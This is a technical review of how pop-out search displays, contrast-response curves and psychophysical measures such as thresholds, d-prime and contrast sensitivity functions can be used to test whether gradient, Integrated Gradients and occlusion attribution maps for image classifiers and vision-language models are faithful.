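| Map | NSS | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Human fixation map | 4.204 | 0.860 |
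| HFT (formula, Fourier-based) | 2.161 | 0.682 |
| GBVS (formula, graph-based) | 1.464 | 0.628 |
| SAM-ResNet (neural network) | 0.967 | 0.600 |
| Central blob | 0.722 | 0.525 |
| DeepGaze II (neural network) | 0.714 | 0.597 |
| SAM-VGG (neural network) | 0.070 | 0.503 |

The human score is a ceiling, because it compares the fixations with a map made from the same fixations. DeepGaze II scored slightly worse than a central blob on NSS. On shuffled AUC, which gives no credit for centre bias, it scored better than the blob but still worse than HFT. DeepGaze II was among the best models of its time on photographs. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) lists its NSS on a standard set of photographs as 2.34.

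HFT suits these displays because it damps strong repeating patterns in an image. It finds them with a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of such patterns. Dozens of identical distractors produce a few very strong patterns, and damping these leaves the odd item. The neural networks were trained on gaze data from photographs, where faces and text attract people, and their training included few displays of this kind. SAM's training set included some synthetic patterns, but they did not help much. Berga and colleagues also suggest that the random placement of targets reduced the benefit of centre bias.

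For most models, the Saliency Index rose with contrast, as it did for human fixations, and it rose faster above the fourth contrast level. HFT had one of the highest values at high contrast. These scores all measure how well the models predict gaze, so they don't evaluate attribution methods.

### P3 and O3

Kotseruba and colleagues removed human gaze from the scoring, and their P3 dataset (psychophysical patterns) has no eye-tracking recordings. It contains 2,514 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each showing 49 items on a jittered 7 by 7 grid. One item differs from the rest in colour (810 images), orientation (864) or size (840). Each image comes with separate masks for the target and the distractors.

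The masks make it possible to calculate the global saliency index:

GSI = (S_target − S_distr) / (S_target + S_distr)

Both terms are average map values, one over the target and the other over the distractors. The index runs from −1, when the map marks only distractors, to 1, when it marks only the target. A map that averages 0.6 over the target and 0.2 over the distractors scores 0.5.

The global saliency index (GSI) excludes the empty space between items, which the Saliency Index counts as part of the surroundings. Suppose the 49 items cover a fifth of the image, and a map gives every item the value 1 and the empty space 0. This map does not distinguish the target from the other items, so its GSI is 0. But the average outside the target is only about 0.2, so its Saliency Index is about 4. A map can therefore get a high Saliency Index just by highlighting all the items equally.

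Kotseruba and colleagues also counted how many looks each model needed to find the target. They took the highest point of the map as the first look, blanked out a small circle around it, moved to the next highest point, and repeated this. They tested 12 older models based on formulas and 8 neural networks. With up to 100 looks, several of the older models found more than 90% of the targets, but DeepGaze II was the only neural network that came close to 90%. With 25 looks, most models missed more than half of the targets, which is no better than chance, since checking 25 of the 49 items at random would find the target 51% of the time. People needed 13 fixations on average and found 98% of targets in a smaller set of similar patterns, though the images and sizes differed.

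The index also showed how each model's response changed as the target differed more from the distractors. A model could find the target without its response varying with that difference. Two older models, BMS and RARE2012, picked out the target almost perfectly even at the smallest differences in hue. IMSIG, also an older model, had trouble with similar colours and improved unevenly as the difference grew. When the target differed in size, two neural networks responded less to larger targets, and a third gave the target less weight than the distractors at every size. Testing at only one contrast could not have distinguished a flat response from a rising one.

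The O3 dataset (odd-one-out) applies the same idea to 2,001 photographs, such as one green apple among red ones. The targets cover nearly 400 kinds of object, and most differ from the objects around them in colour, alone or with other features. O3 has masks, but nobody controlled the contrast between the target and the other objects. The neural network SAM-ResNet came first on O3 and second to last on P3. Kotseruba and colleagues suspect that its learned preference for the centre of the image helped it on photographs but hurt it on P3, where the target can be anywhere.

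They also added odd-one-out images to the training data of two neural networks. After training with extra P3 images, the share of P3 targets found fell from 46% to 45% for ML-Net and from 68% to 64% for SALICON. So a lack of such images in the training data can't fully explain the failures, at least with the amounts they added.

### Where the target's signal goes in a classifier

He and colleagues got a similar ranking on 80 search arrays, in which the target stood out by colour, orientation, density or curvature. They had no fixations for these images, so they marked the targets by hand. Their score amounts to NSS with the target's pixels in place of fixations. Two older models, BMS and GBVS, scored 3.65 and 2.57, while the three neural networks scored between 1.19 and 1.66.

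They then examined the feature maps of VGG-16, an object-recognition network that many gaze-forecasting models use as their first stage. For each layer, they averaged the scores of the ten maps that scored highest on the targets.

| Layer of VGG-16 | Average score on the target |
|---|---|
| conv4-1 | 2.12 |
| conv4-2 | 1.94 |
| conv4-3 | 1.96 |
| conv5-1 | 1.47 |
| conv5-2 | 0.94 |
| conv5-3 (last) | 0.38 |

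The target stands out clearly in the middle of the network but barely in its last convolutional layer. The coarser grid of the conv5 layers may explain part of the decline, but not the drop from 1.47 to 0.38 across those three layers, which all have the same grid. Further training on human gaze raised the last layer's score to 0.98 at most.

This result matters for attribution maps because VGG-16 is a classifier, and Grad-CAM usually takes its map from the last convolutional layer. A Grad-CAM map that misses the target in such a display may be accurate, because the network may have mostly discarded the target by that layer. But a weak signal at some location in a feature map can still influence a class score if later layers give it a large weight, so He and colleagues' numbers cannot serve as the correct answer for an attribution map.

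### Classifiers scored against gaze

Two studies have applied maps from image classifiers to SID4VAM while keeping human gaze as the ground truth.

Figueroa-Flores, Berga and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency for Free*, added a small side branch to a classifier. The branch takes in the image and produces a single coarse map S. At one layer of the classifier, the network multiplies its features R by this map and adds the result to the original features:

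R′ = R · S + R

Where S is 0 the features are unchanged, and where S is 1 they double. The researchers froze the rest of the network and trained only the branch, on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. Training could therefore reduce classification errors only by changing which places the branch amplified, and it used no gaze data. The researchers then compared S with human fixations.

On SID4VAM, the NSS was 1.43 with AlexNet as the classifier, 1.11 with ResNet152 and 0.85 with VGG16. All three exceed DeepGaze II's 0.71, although DeepGaze II was trained on gaze recordings and the branch was not. Figueroa-Flores and colleagues conclude that a network trained to recognise objects learns to attend to places that people find salient.

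Their best result, on 100 synthetic patterns from the CAT2000 dataset, needs more caution. The branch with ResNet152 scored an NSS of 0.86 there. Adding a wide central blob to its maps raised the score to 1.57, the highest in their comparison, but shuffled AUC barely changed, from 0.525 to 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the 1.57 therefore came from centre bias in the human data. On SID4VAM, where targets are placed randomly, the blob raised the NSS only from 1.11 to 1.22.

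The map S also differs from an attribution map because it shows where the network amplifies its features for all classes at once, not how much each place contributes to the score of one class. Setting S to zero in one region at a time and recording the class score would measure that contribution.

*Noise Perturbation for Saliency Prediction with Psychophysical Synthetic Images* (Li, 2022) used Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method, to make maps of SID4VAM images for four classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201), and compared them with human fixation maps. HFT and two other formula-based models agreed with the human maps better than the classifiers did. Li took this as evidence that convolutional networks do not closely reproduce the early stages of human vision.

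That may be true, but either the classifier or the attribution method could cause a mismatch, and the comparison has two further problems. ImageNet has no class for "odd bar out", so each Grad-CAM map explains the score of some unrelated class, for which the target may be irrelevant. The maps are also too coarse for the denser displays. GoogLeNet's last grid has 7 by 7 cells, and some SID4VAM images contain 130 bars, so each cell covers between two and three bars on average. Even if the network responded only to the target, the map would also mark neighbouring bars.

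Li then randomly turned 30% of the pixels black or white and made the maps again. The Grad-CAM maps looked much the same, while those from the formula-based models changed considerably. Nobody had recorded human gaze on the noisy images, so Li could not score these maps. Without a correct answer to compare against, stability is hard to interpret, because a map that doesn't highlight the target in a clean image can easily stay the same when noise hides the target.

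### Parts that carry over to testing attribution maps

In these datasets, the program that draws each image can also save an exact mask of the target, the item that differs, so the tester does not need annotators or eye trackers to locate it. Graded contrast is equally useful because it produces series of images in which only the difference between target and distractors changes. Berga and colleagues have published the program that made SID4VAM, and it can produce finer contrast steps than the original seven levels. With 28 levels, for example, the 33 subtypes would give 924 images. Testers can use displays with no target, or with zero contrast, to see how a map looks when there is nothing to find.

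The classifier's own response at each contrast has to replace the human answer. The mask cannot serve this purpose because it shows only where the images differ, and the classifier may not use that difference. The tester must also choose an output that could plausibly depend on the target, for instance by training a classifier to detect whether a display contains one.

Recent studies have used such displays to test multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh et al., 2025) tests whether models can name the feature that makes one item different in P3 and O3 images. The design of the image, rather than gaze data, determines the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on P3 and 47.6 on O3, where several features can differ at once. LLaVA 1.6, a smaller model, scored 16.3 on P3, close to the roughly 17 that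 a model would get by naming the same feature for every image. These scores pool all contrasts, so they do not show how small a difference each model could detect.

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) varied the size contrast. They drew up to 50 circles of one colour, made one larger than the rest, and asked the model which quarter of the image it was in. GPT-4o was right 43% of the time when the target's radius was 22.5 pixels, 72% at 25 pixels and 83% at 30 pixels. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. These results give a three-point contrast-response curve without using an attribution map. Llama 3.2 90B did poorly at all three sizes and only slightly better at the largest, so human performance could not have been an accurate guide to both models' sensitivity to size.

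Average agreement between models and people does not solve the problem. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed the same displays to 1,250 people and three small multimodal models from Google, and asked whether a plain yellow square or cube was present. Across 18 kinds of display, the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the length of a model's written reasoning as a stand-in for search time. As the number of items grew, the reasoning lengthened faster when the target was present than when it was absent, whereas human search time increases faster when the target is absent.

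Zhang and colleagues found another reversal between people and models when the yellow target was hidden among yellow round items and blue square ones. In displays of 256 items, the models missed at most 9% of targets but reported a target in more than half of the displays that had none. People made more errors when the target was present. Anyone who used the human results as the standard for these displays would have wrongly expected the models to do the same.

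## Measuring what a classifier is sensitive to

Running a classifier on one display at several contrasts gives a series of scores, and the curve fitted to them can be summarised by its threshold and slope. The threshold is the contrast at which the score reaches a chosen level, and the slope is how fast the score rises with contrast at that point. Vision scientists developed this procedure for people. The hard part with networks is choosing which output to record, because most classifiers have no output for the feature being tested.

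### From images to a curve

Take the display of 48 grey bars and one brighter bar. Suppose a network has learned to report whether a display contains an odd bar, and a score above zero means "yes". With the bar always in the same place, the scores might be:

| Contrast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The threshold is a contrast of 0.18, where a straight line between the second and third points crosses zero. The slope is 22 per unit of contrast between 0.2 and 0.3, but only 1 between 0.4 and 0.5. This network detects a very bright bar easily but hardly responds to a further change in its brightness, so a figure for "sensitivity" has to be reported with the contrast at which it applies.

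People do not always give the same answer to the same faint image. Experimenters therefore show it many times and plot the share of "yes" answers. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives a common formula for the fitted curve:

p(c) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) · F(c; α, β)

F is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The threshold α shifts it left or right, and the scale β stretches it, so a smaller β means a steeper curve. The lapse rates γ and κ allow for wrong answers that remain even at the lowest and highest contrasts. In the paper's simulations, larger rewards for correct answers made the curve steeper but left the threshold at about 0.50, so a tester needs to measure both slope and threshold.

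Most trained classifiers are deterministic, so the share of "yes" answers to one fixed image is either 0 or 1. A smooth curve appears only if the tester varies something else, such as the position of the bar or some added noise. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) tested eight ImageNet classifiers on 300 pictures that lay between a duck and a rabbit, and added randomness afterwards. For each picture, it drew random answers according to the classifier's probability of "rabbit", to imitate 19 participants. That makes the results comparable with human data, but the raw score is better for checking an attribution map, because the map explains the score.

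The image format also limits the measurement. Ordinary image files store each channel in 256 steps, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 they cannot record differences smaller than about 0.004. Cai, Yin and colleagues, whose tests of current image encoders are described below, had to feed their networks unrounded numbers because the rounding errors in ordinary files are often larger than the faintest contrasts people can detect.

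### Discriminability and the contrast sensitivity function

A network can raise its share of "yes" answers just by saying "yes" more readily. The small multimodal models that reported a yellow target in more than half of the displays without one would look very sensitive if the tester counted only the targets they found. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

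The hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when the target is present, and the false-alarm rate is the share when it is absent. Z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Z(0.5) = 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A network with 80% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of 1.37 (0.84 + 0.52, summed before rounding). Another with 90% hits and 46% false alarms has a d′ of 1.38. The two are about equally good at telling the displays apart, but the second is more biased towards answering "yes".

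Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold contrast, so a threshold of 0.05 gives a sensitivity of 20. The contrast sensitivity function describes how this sensitivity varies with the spatial frequency of a pattern (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*). The usual pattern is a grating of blurred light and dark stripes, and its spatial frequency is the number of stripe pairs per degree of visual angle or per image. Human sensitivity is highest at middle frequencies.

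Reith and Wandell (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity for Detecting Some, but Not All, Patterns*, compared a network with an ideal observer, which achieves the best performance mathematically possible. The ideal observer knows the pattern and the noise statistics exactly and chooses the likelier answer. They simulated a camera whose pixels each caught about 300 photons on average, with random variation in photon counts as the only noise. They trained a ResNet-18 with two outputs, "present" and "absent", on 300,000 simulated images and tested it on 5,000 new ones. They defined the threshold as the contrast at which d′ reaches 1.5.

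For gratings, ResNet-18's contrast sensitivity was on average 2.86% below the ideal observer's. The network did less well on other patterns. The comparison below also includes a linear support vector machine, a much simpler learning method. The figures for faces and textures come from the 2019 version of Reith and Wandell's paper.

| Pattern | ResNet-18, shortfall from ideal | Support vector machine |
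|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 2.86% | 63.39% |
| Faces | 5.87% | about two-thirds |
| Repetitive textures | 18.18% | 63.74% |
| Irregular textures | about two-thirds | about two-thirds |

The irregular textures came from a simple rule applied row by row, and the ideal observer detected them at about a third of the contrast that ResNet-18 needed. So a tester cannot assume that a network's sensitivity to one pattern holds for another, even with the same architecture, the same noise and plenty of training.

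### Recognition networks at reduced contrast

Much of the early work on contrast in classifiers used photographs and measured accuracy. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 on 16 everyday categories at eight contrast levels. At full contrast, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were right in 91–94% of cases, about as often as people. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 reached 17.5%, while people and the other two networks were at the chance level of 6.25%. As contrast fell, the networks also gave more and more of their answers to a few categories. In a separate experiment with strong noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as a bottle. With such a bias, a contrast-response curve for "bottle" would rise as the evidence disappeared, so the tester needs the score at zero contrast for comparison.

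In *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018) tested eight ImageNet networks on 50,000 photographs at eleven contrast levels, from 1% to 100%. Inception-V3 kept most of its accuracy down to 15% contrast, and three VGG networks kept most of theirs down to 40%. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets lost accuracy quickly as contrast fell. GoogLeNet was more accurate than VGG-16 at full contrast but clearly less accurate at 40%.

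Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner then looked for the layer that absorbed changes in contrast. At each position in each of the first five convolutional layers, they recorded which kernel (a small learned pattern detector) responded most strongly, and counted how often it stayed the same across contrasts. In Inception-V3, the share that stayed the same was 0.94 in the first layer, 0.61 in the third and 0.98 in the fifth. The third layer is the last before max-pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. All four networks that tolerated low contrast had more than one convolutional layer before max-pooling, while the other four had only one. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner suggest that the extra layers absorb the contrast changes.

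Eight networks that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for that. Later results point to training instead. *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) found that a few extra passes through training images of varied contrast made pretrained networks almost perfectly invariant to contrast, whatever their architecture. Their accuracy at full contrast stayed the same or improved. Two copies of one network can therefore be equally accurate on ordinary photographs yet differ greatly in their sensitivity to contrast.

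Whole-image contrast is also different from feature contrast. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's formula moves every pixel towards middle grey:

new value = k · old value + (1 − k) / 2

With k = 0.5, the bright bar in our display goes from 0.7 to 0.6 and the grey bars stay at 0.5, so the feature contrast halves from 0.2 to 0.1. But the black background also rises to 0.25. Any change in the output could come from the background, so a curve made this way would not isolate the network's response to the bar.

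### A classifier with no class for "tilted bar"

An ImageNet network's score for "nail" or "matchstick" may well change with the angle of a tilted bar, and a tester can measure this. But the choice of class is arbitrary, and a constant score for "nail" would not show that the network is insensitive to tilt. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox of image sets based on 30 psychological findings, uses a network's own classes mainly for images, such as line drawings, that still show objects the network has learned. For other images, testers have to add an output or do without one.

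The most direct way to measure a classifier's contrast sensitivity is to train the network on the detection task. The resulting curve describes the retrained network, and *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* shows how much even brief retraining can change the sensitivity being measured. Reith and Wandell went further and trained a new network for every pattern at every contrast level. Their curves combine results from many networks, each specialised in one contrast, and may not match the curve of any single network. This suited their aim of finding the limits of an architecture. To test an attribution method, one would instead train a single network on mixed contrasts, freeze its weights, and use it for both the curve and the maps. The curve would not describe the network as it was before training, but this does not affect the test, because the maps also describe the trained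 network.

A linear readout leaves the network unchanged. The tester freezes it, takes the activations h(x) at some layer, and trains only a weighted sum on top:

y(x) = w · h(x) + b

*Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks* (Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner, 2023) measured the contrast sensitivity of 240 pretrained networks. The researchers trained a readout to pick the higher-contrast photograph of two, then tested it on pairs in which one image contained a grating. Many networks had a human-like contrast sensitivity function, with a peak at middle frequencies for light–dark gratings and a steady decline for coloured ones. The function's shape depended on the network's training task and on the layer. Networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise came closest to the human function.

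This curve describes the frozen layers and the readout together. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) object in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* that a readout trained to compare contrast biases the result. The bias matters less here because the frozen layers and the readout together form a classifier, and one can compare an attribution map of y with the curve of y. It would be a mistake to apply the curve to the network's original classes, because the readout may rely on information that the score for "nail" doesn't use.

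The alternative is to measure how far the internal activations move when the contrast changes. With x₀ for the display at zero contrast and x_c for the same display at contrast c, the distance is

D(c) = ‖h(x_c) − h(x₀)‖

This method needs no training, and h is the original network. But the distance includes all changes in activation, even those that don't affect the class score. Suppose a class score is the first of two activations minus the second. If a brighter bar raises both activations by 1, the distance is 1.41 but the score doesn't change. A large distance therefore shows that the bar changes the network's activations, but it doesn't show that any class score depends on the bar.

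Dekel (2017), in *Human Perception in Computer Vision*, measured how much a network's activations change when a grating replaces a plain grey image. For each frequency and contrast, he averaged each unit's activation over 250 gratings with random angles and positions, subtracted its activation for the grey image, and averaged the absolute differences over the layer. In the output layer of VGG-19, the change was almost exactly proportional to the logarithm of contrast (R² = 98%). Each doubling of contrast changed the output by about the same amount, so the slope per unit of contrast was ten times as steep at 0.05 as at 0.5. When the learned weights were scrambled, R² fell to 60%, which suggests that the regularity came mostly from training.

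That comparison with a scrambled network is worth copying, because the experiment itself can also produce the curve. In *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023) repeated a classic test in which the observer cancels the tint of a coloured light by adding other lights. A "network" that returned its input unchanged produced curves very similar to the human ones, but the resemblance faded when they chose different cancelling lights. A researcher who tested only a trained network might have attributed the human-like curves to its training.

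Dekel also points out that human thresholds and network distances are measured in opposite ways. A human experiment fixes the response and looks for the contrast that produces it, whereas a distance is usually the response to a fixed contrast. In VGG-19's output, a grating with a frequency of 75 at full contrast caused about the same change as one with a frequency of 12 at a contrast of 0.18. Measured by the contrast needed, the network is therefore more than five times as sensitive to the coarser grating, even though its response at high contrast hardly varies with frequency. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* calls its curves contrast sensitivity functions, but plots the distance from a flat image at one low contrast for every frequency. Converting such distances into thresholds requires measuring them at several contrasts and interpolating.

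Autoencoders avoid the readout problem because their output is an image, so the tester can measure sensitivity by dividing the contrast of the output grating by that of the input grating. In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021), the best network's sensitivity curve differed from the human one by a root-mean-square error of 11%. Deeper networks performed better at their task, but their curves were less like the human one. The method does not transfer to classifiers because they don't output an image.

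### Current encoders and multimodal models

Cai and colleagues measured distances in 45 encoders, the parts of larger systems that turn an image into features. They included DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SAM-2, which serve as the first stage of many current vision systems. For each encoder they compared the features of a patterned image, T, with those of a reference image, R, by the angle between them:

S = (1/π) · arccos[T · R / (‖T‖ ‖R‖)]

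None of the encoders followed the human contrast sensitivity function. DINOv2 responded most to middle frequencies, as humans do, while the responses of OpenCLIP and SAM-2 varied erratically from one frequency to the next.

The angle may be a poor choice of distance measure. Cai and colleagues tried several measures and kept the one that agreed best with human data. That is reasonable for asking how human-like an encoder can look, but it lets human vision influence what should be a measurement of the model. Multiplying all the features by the same factor also leaves the angle, and therefore S, at zero, even though it can change a class score computed from those features.

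Comparing distances between a layer's activations can give a different result about its sensitivity than applying a linear readout to them. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed gratings at 36 angles to vision transformers trained in five different ways, and measured whether gratings with similar angles produced similar activations. In most of the networks, this correspondence rose in the early layers and later fell. It lasted until about 60% of the way through DINOv2 and DINOv3 but had collapsed after 10% in AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. In MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer. Yet a linear readout could recover the angle throughout the networks, even where the distances no longer reflected it. A late layer would therefore appear insensitive to orientation if tested with distances but sensitive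 if tested with a readout. All the gratings had full contrast, so the experiment measures tuning to angle but not a contrast threshold.

A model that answers questions can simply be given one. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed patches of filtered noise at 160 contrasts to eight open models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA, and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. They fitted the share of "yes" answers with a Weibull function:

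P(c) = 1 − exp[−(c/α)^β]

The threshold is the contrast at which P = 0.5, which equals α · (ln 2)^(1/β). For α = 0.1 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.083, which gives a sensitivity of 12. The shape of the resulting function correlated with the human one at 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, but at only 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Questioning the model tests all of it without a trained readout or a chosen distance, but the result can depend on the wording of the question, just as it can on those choices. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tried 25 wordings, for instance replacing "pattern" with "structure" or "texture", and the InternVL2.5 models' answers depended heavily on the wording. LLaVA-1.5's answers varied less, which could reflect stable perception or just a tendency to give the same answer. The Weibull formula cannot separate the two because it assumes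 that the model never answers "yes" to a blank image. Reporting d′ would have helped to distinguish them.

### Why an average need not hold for one image

An attribution map explains the output for one image, whereas most of the curves above average over many. The average curve can have a shape that no single image's curve has. Suppose a network switches abruptly from "absent" to "present" as the bar's contrast increases, at 0.1 when the bar is in one position and at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in four others. Averaged over the five positions, the detection rate climbs in even steps from 20% to 100%, so the response looks gradual even though it is abrupt at every position.

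Opposite responses can also cancel when averaged. If a brighter bar raises the score by 3 on a dark background and lowers it by 3 on a light one, the average curve is flat, and a map that correctly marks the bar on either background would seem wrong. Dekel's distance has this weakness for single units, because he averaged over the gratings before taking absolute values. A unit whose activation rises for some gratings and falls equally for others adds nothing to the total.

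Measured sensitivity to a pattern varies a good deal with its surroundings. *JLD* (2026), which derives a measure of visual difference from a frozen image encoder, added gratings with a period of eight pixels to 16 images. The response to the same grating was weaker where the surrounding part of the image was busier, with a median rank correlation of −0.89 between response and local contrast. People show the same effect, called masking. Similarly, when Dekel added the same noise to 1,080 image patches, the change in VGG-19's activations differed between patches, and these differences accounted for 60% of the variation in how easily people noticed the noise.

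Cai and colleagues' results show that testing on plain backgrounds would not have revealed this. OpenCLIP's sensitivity to gratings showed no consistent pattern on a uniform field, but on a patterned background its responses followed the human masking data quite closely. The distractors in a pop-out display also form a patterned background.

The curve for checking a map should therefore come from the same display that the map explains, with the positions, distractors and background kept fixed and only the target's contrast changed. This takes little compute, since 20 contrast levels need 20 runs of the network. If the tester also wants d′, adding small random noise to that display will supply the variation. Reith and Wandell's procedure works this way, with one fixed pattern per network and new noise on every image.

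## What gradient and perturbation maps should show as contrast rises

The values an attribution map should contain depend on the attribution method as well as the contrast-response curve. Some methods estimate the curve's slope at the current contrast, while others estimate how far the output has risen from a reference point. A small model with a known formula makes it possible to calculate both.

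### A worked response model

Take a display with one target of brightness t on a uniform background of brightness b, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's output depends only on the contrast c = t − b:

f(c) = c² / (c² + 0.04)

The output is 0 when the target matches the background, 0.5 at a contrast of 0.2, and close to 1 at high contrast. Because of the square, a target darker than the background raises the output as much as a brighter one. The derivative is

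f′(c) = 0.08c / (c² + 0.04)²

The last column of the table gives the target's score under occlusion that paints it in the background colour and under Integrated Gradients with a baseline where the target has zero contrast. The two methods agree here.

| Contrast | Output | Gradient | Gradient times contrast | Target removed, or Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
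| 0.1 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The gradient is highest at a contrast of about 0.12 and then falls. Between contrasts of 0.1 and 0.8, the output rises almost fivefold, while the gradient drops to less than a twentieth of its value at 0.1. In a series of plain gradient maps, the target would therefore fade as the model's confidence increased. The maps would still be correct, because at high contrast, brightening the target slightly barely changes the output.

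Gradient times contrast equals 2f(1 − f), so it rises until the output reaches 0.5 and then falls. The target gets the same score at contrasts of 0.05 and 0.8, so a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the target had hardly any effect or nearly its full effect.

The last column follows from a theorem in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025). If a model depends on a single input, any method that satisfies completeness and gives inputs without influence a score of zero must assign that input the whole difference in output. With the background held fixed, the target's brightness is the only input, so its score must be f(c) − f(0).

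### Saturation in trained networks

The flat part of the curve is an example of saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, examined how common saturation is in GoogLeNet by brightening 30 ImageNet photographs in steps from black. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, in most cases by 20% of full brightness. The raw class scores levelled off too, so softmax was not the only cause. Brightening a photograph this way also raises all its contrasts, so the 20% figure does not describe the network's response to any one feature.

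In one photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay above the camera or to its left. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability of "reflex camera" rose from 0.9938 to 0.9966, and they concluded that the gradient had failed to show which pixels were important. The experiment supports that conclusion if "important" means contributing to the output, but it does not show that the gradient mismeasured the effect of tiny changes, because blacking out an area is a large change.

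The worked model's gradient approaches zero as the output levels off, but Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that gradients in real networks stay well above zero there. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they split the path from baseline to image at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, this point came on average 28% of the way along. They added up the absolute pixel scores from each part of the path. The total for the flat part, after the split, was about 2.5 times the total for the steep part before it in Inception-v3, and 1.8 times in ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

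By completeness, the signed scores from the flat part can add up to only 10% of the change in output, so most of the positive and negative scores there must cancel. This affects how a tester should measure a map, because the signed total over the target can follow the contrast-response curve while the total of the absolute values mostly reflects scores that cancel.

Softmax adds to the problem when the output is a probability p. Miglani and colleagues show that softmax multiplies the gradient of the raw score by p(1 − p), apart from terms for the other classes. At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so the gradient map of a confident prediction can be very faint even if the raw score is still rising with contrast.

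### Local sensitivity and total contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* calls methods that measure sensitivity local and those that measure a feature's total contribution global. It illustrates the difference with a formula for someone's capital in ten years:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The local scores of the two investments are 1.05 and 10. If the person puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, they contribute 1,050 and 100. The second investment is the better place for the next dollar, but the first accounts for most of the capital.

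*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found the same difference in a network trained on a regression task with known effects. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both gave each of the three inputs with linear effects a score of about one. That is the correct slope, but it does not show how much the input contributed to a particular prediction. Both methods measured sensitivity, though SmoothGrad's scores varied less.

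No redesign of the map can fully combine the two quantities. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) consider models made of linear pieces and ask for two properties. The map should stay the same within a piece, since the sensitivity does, and it should be possible to recover the output from the map. They prove that no attribution map can have both in general. Their example uses a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returns:

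| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three points the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet the ranking reverses between the first point and the last. A measure of total contribution should reverse in this way, because x₂ had the larger effect during the first part of each path, although Srinivas and Fleuret call the reversal counterintuitive.

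A test can unintentionally favour one of these quantities. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image in small steps and record how quickly accuracy falls. They expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful method, and it did best. But the gradient by definition best predicts the effect of a very small step, so their test ranks methods as measures of local sensitivity. It would penalise a method that correctly gave a high-contrast target a score of 0.94.

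Infidelity, a score from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), can favour either quantity. It compares the change that a map φ predicts for an alteration I with the actual change, and averages the squared error over many alterations:

infidelity = average of (I · φ − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

In the worked model at a contrast of 0.8, if every alteration removes all of the target's contrast, the map with the lowest infidelity gives the target 0.94 / 0.8 = 1.18, its contribution per unit of contrast. If the alterations are tiny, that map gives the target the gradient, 0.14. The paper recommends comparing local and global explanations separately.

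The same applies to a check that correlates the map's score for the target with the classifier's output. Over the five contrasts in the first table, the rank correlation with the output is 1 for Integrated Gradients, 0 for gradient times contrast and −0.7 for the plain gradient, although all three are calculated exactly. The plain gradient's correlation would be 1 if the tester compared it with the slope of the curve instead. The tester therefore has to state which quantity the check scores before counting a low correlation as a failure.

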